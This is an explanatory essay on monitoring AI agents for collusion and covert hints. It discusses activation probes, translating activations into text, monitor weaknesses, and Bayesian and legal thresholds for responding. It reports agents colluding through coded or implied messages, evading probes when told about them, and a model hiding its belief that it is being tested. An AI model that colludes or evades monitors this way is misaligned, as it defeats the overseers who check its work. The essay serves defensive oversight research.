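Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best method's AUROC stayed close to 1.00 on STEGO but was 0.64 on TRANSFER, where the other methods ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. The probes therefore worked best when two agents used a code, which is the form of communication least like a hint.

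### Did the probes detect the collusion or the instruction?

In NARCBench, every colluder was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests this on committees of three to eight agents, using NARCBench's scenarios and a smaller Qwen3 model. Some agents got the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided to refuse.

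A probe built with NARCBench's method did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second probe, trained on examples that included refusers and other innocent agents, separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, before any vote took place. But when the same replies were scored again with the instruction and the private messages deleted from what the model read, its AUROC for separating the two groups fell to 0.61. In repeats with two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

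Part of this drop could have come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input. To check, the researchers told agents about the scheme and let each one decide whether to join. They then trained another probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused, so the probe couldn't rely on the instruction. With the instruction removed, it still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. The activations therefore contain some information about the agent's decision, but the signal is weak. The best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and its worst false alarms were for agents coordinating honestly in private.

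This matters for hints because the overseer most needs to know what the agent decided. Like an agent instructed to collude, an agent that receives an improper hint may have understood the proposal and declined. A probe that responds to the proposal would flag the agent anyway.

The test most like detecting a hint used agents whose prompts did not tell them to collude. The researchers trained some agents to push the wrong option, then gave every agent the same honest prompt. They scored 474 messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for that option, so the text contained little evidence of collusion. The probe trained on instructed agents separated these messages from those of honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.99, and the probe trained on decisions reached 0.89.

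This suggests that probes can find a hidden aim behind harmless-looking text, though they may instead have detected some other trace that the training left in the colluders' activations. The thresholds set for instructed agents also transferred poorly. The first probe flagged every colluding group but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones, while the second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of colluding groups.

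The same study also tried to measure how much collusion any reader of the public discussion could have detected. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. A detector that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers treat this as an upper limit for monitors that read text, but several of their own text monitors did better, and the best caught 25%. The discussions must therefore have contained clues beyond the agents' stated positions. These could include tone or implied meaning, but the study doesn't separate the two.

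Both benchmarks mainly involve collusion that researchers asked for. The NARCBench researchers also tried their probes on Qwen3 agents that had to judge each other's work, although a software fault kept them from sharing enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted work improperly. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Only two of those 229 rounds contained any written sign of collusion, though the researchers aren't sure whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports an AUROC of 0.50 for its own probe on another set of runs from the same environment. A simple word-counting detector reached 0.89 on those runs because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

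Agents that know about a probe can also weaken it. In the committee study, recall fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when they also told colluders to avoid detection. Much of the loss came from a general drop in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered a good deal of it.

### Turning internal activity into text

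A probe answers only the question its developer trained it to answer. A monitor for hints would ideally have a description of what the agent was trying to convey, whatever that was. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses two copies of the model under study:

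1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Vague descriptions produce poor reconstructions, so training pushes the first copy to include useful detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They also tested automated auditors on identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Auditors with access to the descriptions did better than the alternatives.

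If the method can find a model's unstated belief that it is being tested, it might also find implicatures, which differ in that the model is trying to convey them to someone. In the release example, a description might mention that the second agent expected the other to skip the load test. That would help settle whether the speaker intended the hint, which text alone often can't do.

The main reason for caution is that training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy with the reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so a useful description could still mislead a person who reads it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their audit findings with other methods. An overseer would need similar confirmation before relying on a description, for example by checking whether the agent behaves differently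 when Dana is at work.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is putting more effort into monitors that use activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore catch less over time. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

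### How the designs compare

The evidence available to an overseer depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs its own agents on models with public weights can record the models' activations as well as the agents' behaviour. If it rents a model from another company, usually only that other company can inspect the model's internals. When agents from several companies meet in a marketplace, each overseer may see only messages and actions.

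| Design | Access needed | Evidence used | Tested on implied meaning? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads text | Messages, ideally with roles and incentives | What the words suggest in context | Yes, by Kaushik and colleagues | Misses many hints at a low false-positive rate |
| Measure of steganography | Messages, the receiving model and a trusted model | How much more a message helps the receiver than the trusted model | Only on tone, in loan summaries | A hint can help both models equally |
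| Check of actions against the record | Actions and the information available beforehand | Actions that the record can't justify | No; the support is a theorem | Misses hints that push an agent the way the record already points |
| Tests of dependence between agents | Behaviour over many runs, and matched honest runs | Links between agents that chance and shared habits don't explain | No, and the design has no measured results yet | Can't detect a hint that happens only once |
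| Activation probes | Activations of every agent | Similarity to the activations of known colluders | No | May detect that an agent received a proposal, not that it accepted |
| Translation of activations into text | Activations, and a translator trained for that model | A written description of internal activity | No | The description may be wrong |

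## How much suspicion should be enough to act?

All of these monitors make mistakes, so an overseer has to decide how much evidence justifies a response. That depends on how accurate the monitor is, how rare collusion is, and the downsides of responding.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 conversations between pairs of agents, and 100 of them are collusive. The monitor catches half of those at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is better than most of the text monitors Kaushik and colleagues tested on hints. It flags 50 collusive conversations and 4,995 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the conversations it flags are collusive.

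The flags are still informative. A collusive conversation is ten times as likely as an innocent one to set off the monitor (50% against 5%), a factor called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of collusion before the flag, 1 to 999, by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 999 after it, or a probability of about 1%. Kaplow (2013) points out in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that various legal standards also take the form of a threshold that the strength of the evidence must exceed.

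Courts have an advantage over monitors that read every conversation, because people seldom sue or prosecute without some reason. *A Bayesian Model of the Litigation Game* (2015) considers a court that judges correctly nine times out of ten. If half of all defendants had done wrong, one in ten of those it held liable would be innocent. If only one in a thousand had done wrong, more than 99% would be innocent. Real courts are closer to the first case because their defendants have already been filtered in this way.

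An overseer can learn more by keeping a record for each pair of agents. Suppose that 1 pair in 1,000 colludes, and does so in every conversation. If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the pair is colluding by ten.

| Flags in a row | Odds of collusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
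| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

Conversations without a flag count as well. The monitor passes over a colluding pair 50% of the time and an innocent pair 95% of the time, so each clean conversation roughly halves the odds. Three flags in ten conversations leave the probability at about 1%, no higher than one flag in one conversation. An overseer who counts only the flags will end up suspecting every pair that talks a lot. (If guilty pairs collude only now and then, a flag and a clean conversation are both weaker evidence about the pair.)

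Flags on the same pair are rarely independent, because the same thing tends to cause them. Two agents that schedule staff will mention holidays every day, and a monitor that flags one such remark will probably flag the next. Even a small share of such pairs can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 innocent pairs does work that triggers a flag every time, while the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Out of 100,000 pairs, about 1,000 innocent ones would then get three flags in a row, compared with 12 or 13 if flags were independent. The probability that a pair with three flags is colluding would fall from 50% to 1.2%.

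Having a similar model reread the conversation doesn't help much, since it will probably make the same mistake. A different kind of evidence helps more, such as a log showing that nobody ran the load test. The overseer can also measure the false alarm rate directly by counting how often honest pairs with the same job collect three flags.

### A rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the agents are colluding, *H* the harm if they are, *s* the share of that harm a response would avert, and *c* the cost of the response. An overseer who does nothing expects to lose *p* × *H*. One who responds expects to lose *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) + *c*. Responding is therefore better when:

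*p* × *H* × *s* > *c*

An overseer might see one flag in a conversation, so that *p* is 1%, and put the possible harm at 10,000 in whatever units it uses. Asking the agents a question might avert 20% of the harm, an expected benefit of 20, with a loss of 1, so the question is well worth asking. Shutting the task down might avert 95%, an expected benefit of 95, but with a loss of 500, so the overseer should leave the task running. Across all 5,045 flags in the first example, the questions would avert 100,000 in harm with a loss of about 5,000, while the shutdowns would avert 475,000 with a loss of 2.5 million.

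With these numbers, solving for *p* gives an action threshold of 0.05% for the question and 5.3% for the shutdown. The question's threshold is below the base rate of 0.1%, so the question is worth asking even when the monitor has flagged nothing. The overseer may as well make it a standing rule that agents state important requests explicitly.

Koppl (2018) gives a similar rule for a court, which should convict if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. In that rule, convicting does harm only if the defendant is innocent, whereas a shutdown delays the work whether or not the agents were colluding. The difference is small when collusion is improbable. If the loss of 500 counted only when the agents were innocent, the threshold for a shutdown would be 5% instead of 5.3%.

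Either rule requires only a probability, so the overseer can take precautions without the knowledge that blame may require. The hard part is estimating the harm. If a skipped load test could do ten times as much damage as the overseer assumed, a single flag would justify the shutdown. Decisions about less disruptive responses depend less on this estimate. After one flag, the question is worth asking for any harm above 500.

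### Responses between a question and a shutdown

An overseer has other options, and more than one may pass the test. The table gives invented values for five responses, again for a harm of 10,000. The last column gives the probability above which each response has a greater net benefit than those listed before it.

| Response | Harm averted | Cost | Worth its cost above | Best single choice above |
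|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explicit restatement | 20% | 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Require a stated reason | 30% | 5 | 0.17% | 0.4% |
| Separate the agents | 50% | 20 | 0.4% | 0.75% |
| Send the case to a person | 80% | 120 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Stop the task | 95% | 500 | 5.3% | 25% |

With these values, the overseer should separate the agents after one flag, send the case to a person after two and stop the task after three, if the flags are independent. Stopping the task after two flags would be better than doing nothing, but sending the case to a person would be better still.

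Requiring a reason means the software won't let an agent skip a check until it records why. The overseer can compare that reason with the logs, and the agent can't easily change it later. Separating the agents means giving one of them a new partner, or having a model that hasn't seen the conversation do the next step. This interrupts a scheme between two particular agents, but does less against copies of one model that would make the same choice anyway. A person can look at evidence the monitor never had, but people are slow, and a reviewer who gets 5,000 cases, of which 50 are real, will soon stop reading carefully.

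The law mostly works with a single threshold. Spottswood's *Proof Discontinuities and Civil Settlements* compares ordinary civil cases, where damages jump from nothing to the full amount once the jury's confidence passes 50%, with rules under which the sanction would rise steadily with confidence. Teichman (2018) discusses a similar approach in criminal law, where specially drafted offences need less evidence in practice and carry lighter punishments. A conspirator can exploit a single threshold by staying just below it, like the driver whose remark falls between the two officers' thresholds. A steadily rising response would suit hints between agents because each rise in suspicion would bring slightly more scrutiny, leaving no safe level to aim for.

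Parole is a closer legal precedent. The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed making it easier to convict people with serious criminal records. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* suggests that most of the benefit could come from giving violent felons long periods of supervised release on condition that they commit no new crimes. A court could then try a new offence as a parole violation, which needs less proof than a conviction. An AI agent's permissions are conditional from the start, so a developer can withdraw one on modest evidence without claiming to have proved misconduct.

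### What a request to be explicit can do

When the agent answered a question about the load test with "Dana's on leave until Monday," an overseer could have stopped the message and asked whether the agent meant that the release should wait for Dana or go out untested. The overseer could then have delivered only its reply to that question.

Whatever the agent replies, it gives up the second reading that made its original remark deniable. If it says the release should wait, the other agent receives an instruction to wait, and if the other agent skips the test anyway, neither can claim that the message was unclear. If it says the release should go out untested, it has openly proposed skipping the test, which even a simple filter can recognise. If it gives another vague answer, the overseer can refuse to deliver it. This does little harm to an honest agent, which could have just answered the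 question.

An innocent answer, like a bare denial, is almost no evidence of what the agent meant the first time, so the overseer shouldn't clear a pair's record because of it.

The question may also come too late. If the second agent has already read the remark about Dana, it can treat the explicit answer as meant only for the overseer and skip the test anyway, so the overseer still has to check whether the test ran. An agent that remembers earlier exchanges could also learn which remarks draw questions and which go unchallenged, so there is good reason to ask some questions at random.

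A question has to be neutral to work. Asking "Are you suggesting that we skip the load test?" may give an agent an idea it didn't have. If the other agent can see the question, it also makes the hint explicit to both of them.

### Ten guilty for one innocent

William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, made a famous case for waiting for strong evidence when he wrote that it was "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". According to *n Guilty Men*, law students learn this ten-to-one ratio early. *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (2025) revisits the conventional reading of the passage.

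*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) explains that the ratio of errors depends on how accurate the evidence is and how many defendants are guilty, as well as on how certain jurors must be. The ratio therefore doesn't require jurors to be 91% certain, as many people infer from ten being 91% of eleven. The table of flags shows how far the ratio of errors can be from the odds of guilt. Suppose each pair has three conversations and the overseer acts only on pairs with three flags. The probability of guilt is then 50%, but seven colluding pairs escape for every innocent pair that suffers. With four conversations and four flags, the probability is 91%, but 150 colluding pairs escape for every innocent one that suffers.

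Few lawyers take the number ten literally. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats it as shorthand for preferring false acquittals to false convictions, even if that makes verdicts somewhat less accurate. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who reports that judges usually put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at a probability between 75% and 95%.

Economists have added arguments based on deterrence and cost rather than sympathy for the innocent. Punishment deters people only if they fare worse when guilty than when innocent, so convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that false convictions weaken deterrence more than false acquittals if people dislike risk, losses or the punishment of innocents. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) point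 out that a false conviction also means paying for a pointless punishment, while a false acquittal saves the expense.

Frequent wrongful convictions also make a criminal record less informative, as Mungan (2017) argues in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*. The same is true of monitor flags. If 99% of an overseer's flags are false, the next reviewer has little reason to care that an agent was flagged.

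In antitrust law, Wright and Mungan's *The Easterbrook Theorem* starts from Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that wrongly condemning a company does more harm than wrongly clearing one. They conclude that, if he is right, courts should require more than a bare balance of probabilities. Someone who thinks that missed cartels do more harm than wrongful condemnations can use the same reasoning to support a weaker standard.

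*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues against Blackstone's principle. The principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and its usual modern defence considers only the harm an error does in an individual case. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone who was wrongly acquitted. In the model in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), a lower standard of proof makes offences less common, but more of the people convicted are innocent.

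The argument for acting early is stronger for AI agents than for people in one respect. One guilty person who escapes is only one person, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a model that colludes, so missing the problem in one pair means missing it in the others. That is a reason to investigate on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify penalising the model in training on the same evidence. If 99% of the flags are false, the penalties mostly teach the model to avoid whatever innocent talk sets off the monitor. For example, agents might stop mentioning that a colleague is away, even when their partners need to know.

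### Who deserves the protections of an accused person?

Blackstone was writing about defendants who could be hanged. Delaying an agent's message by an hour does far less harm, and the developer can resume a paused task. The case for favouring the accused is also weaker outside criminal law. Hazel notes in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* that scholars generally assume mistakes in civil cases are equally harmful in either direction. For most responses to a suspicious message, the overseer therefore doesn't need to add a presumption of innocence to the rule for acting, because the rule already accounts for the harm of disrupting honest work.

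The evidence needed to justify some responses would change if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. Deleting a model or altering its character might then require much better evidence, while asking a model to restate a message would require no more than it does now.

A flag on an agent can harm the person using it, even if the software was at fault. A company may suspend a customer's account, or an employer may suspect the engineer who set up the task. But an agent may have started hinting without its user's knowledge, so there could be a 90% chance that two agents colluded and only a very small chance that their user wanted them to.

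An overseer should decide separately what to do about an agent and what to do about its user. Weak evidence can be enough to delay an agent's message. Before acting against the user, the overseer needs evidence of what the user did, such as the instructions they wrote. The user should also be told what the suspicion is, have a chance to respond and be able to appeal to someone other than the person who raised it. These protections take little effort if the overseer reserves them for the few cases where it considers acting against a user. Privacy is a concern even before anyone is suspected, because a monitor that reads every conversation also reads what innocent users told their agents.

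### People go easy on ambiguous violations

Overseers may choose a sensible threshold that the people reviewing cases don't apply. Psychologists have used a three-player game to measure how people respond to ambiguity. The first player divides some money with the second. The third has no stake in the division but can pay to take money away from the first. In the clear version, the third player knows that the first started with 10 units, so passing on only one or two is plainly unfair. In the ambiguous version, the third player knows only that the first started with between 2 and 10 units.

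In the first experiment, which had 164 students, participants took away an average of 10.8 units over a set of unequal divisions in the clear version and 6.1 in the ambiguous one. Two more experiments also found that ambiguity cut punishment by about half. Some of this may be good judgment, since a person who starts with 2 units and gives away 1 has been fair. A later experiment checked for this by using a range of 2 to 18 units in the ambiguous version, so that the average matched the 10 units in the clear one. People still punished less in the ambiguous version.

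Another experiment let some participants find out how much the first player had started with, in exchange for a slightly lower chance of winning a €5 voucher. This cost them about eight cents on average, and only 36% chose to pay it. Those who did punished more than people who had known from the start, although this may be because people who care about fairness were more willing to pay. Participants reported more worry about being unfair when the situation was ambiguous, but the experiments didn't consistently show that this worry was why they held back.

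The players were strangers playing for small sums, and they didn't have the duty that a paid reviewer has. Still, Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their model overseer, which penalised hints less than open proposals.

Jurors can instead err toward convicting too readily. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that many people consider controlling crime at least as important as avoiding wrongful convictions, and that many jurors are not inclined to hold the state to its high burden of proof. *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, describes earlier research in which mock jurors who considered false acquittals at least as harmful as wrongful convictions were more likely to convict.

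Two reviewers could therefore read the same hint, agree on how probable collusion is, and still make opposite decisions. A developer can reduce this variation by asking reviewers only for the probability and deciding in advance what happens at each level. The voucher experiment also suggests that the clarifying question should be automatic, because most participants didn't resolve the ambiguity when doing so was optional and cost eight cents.
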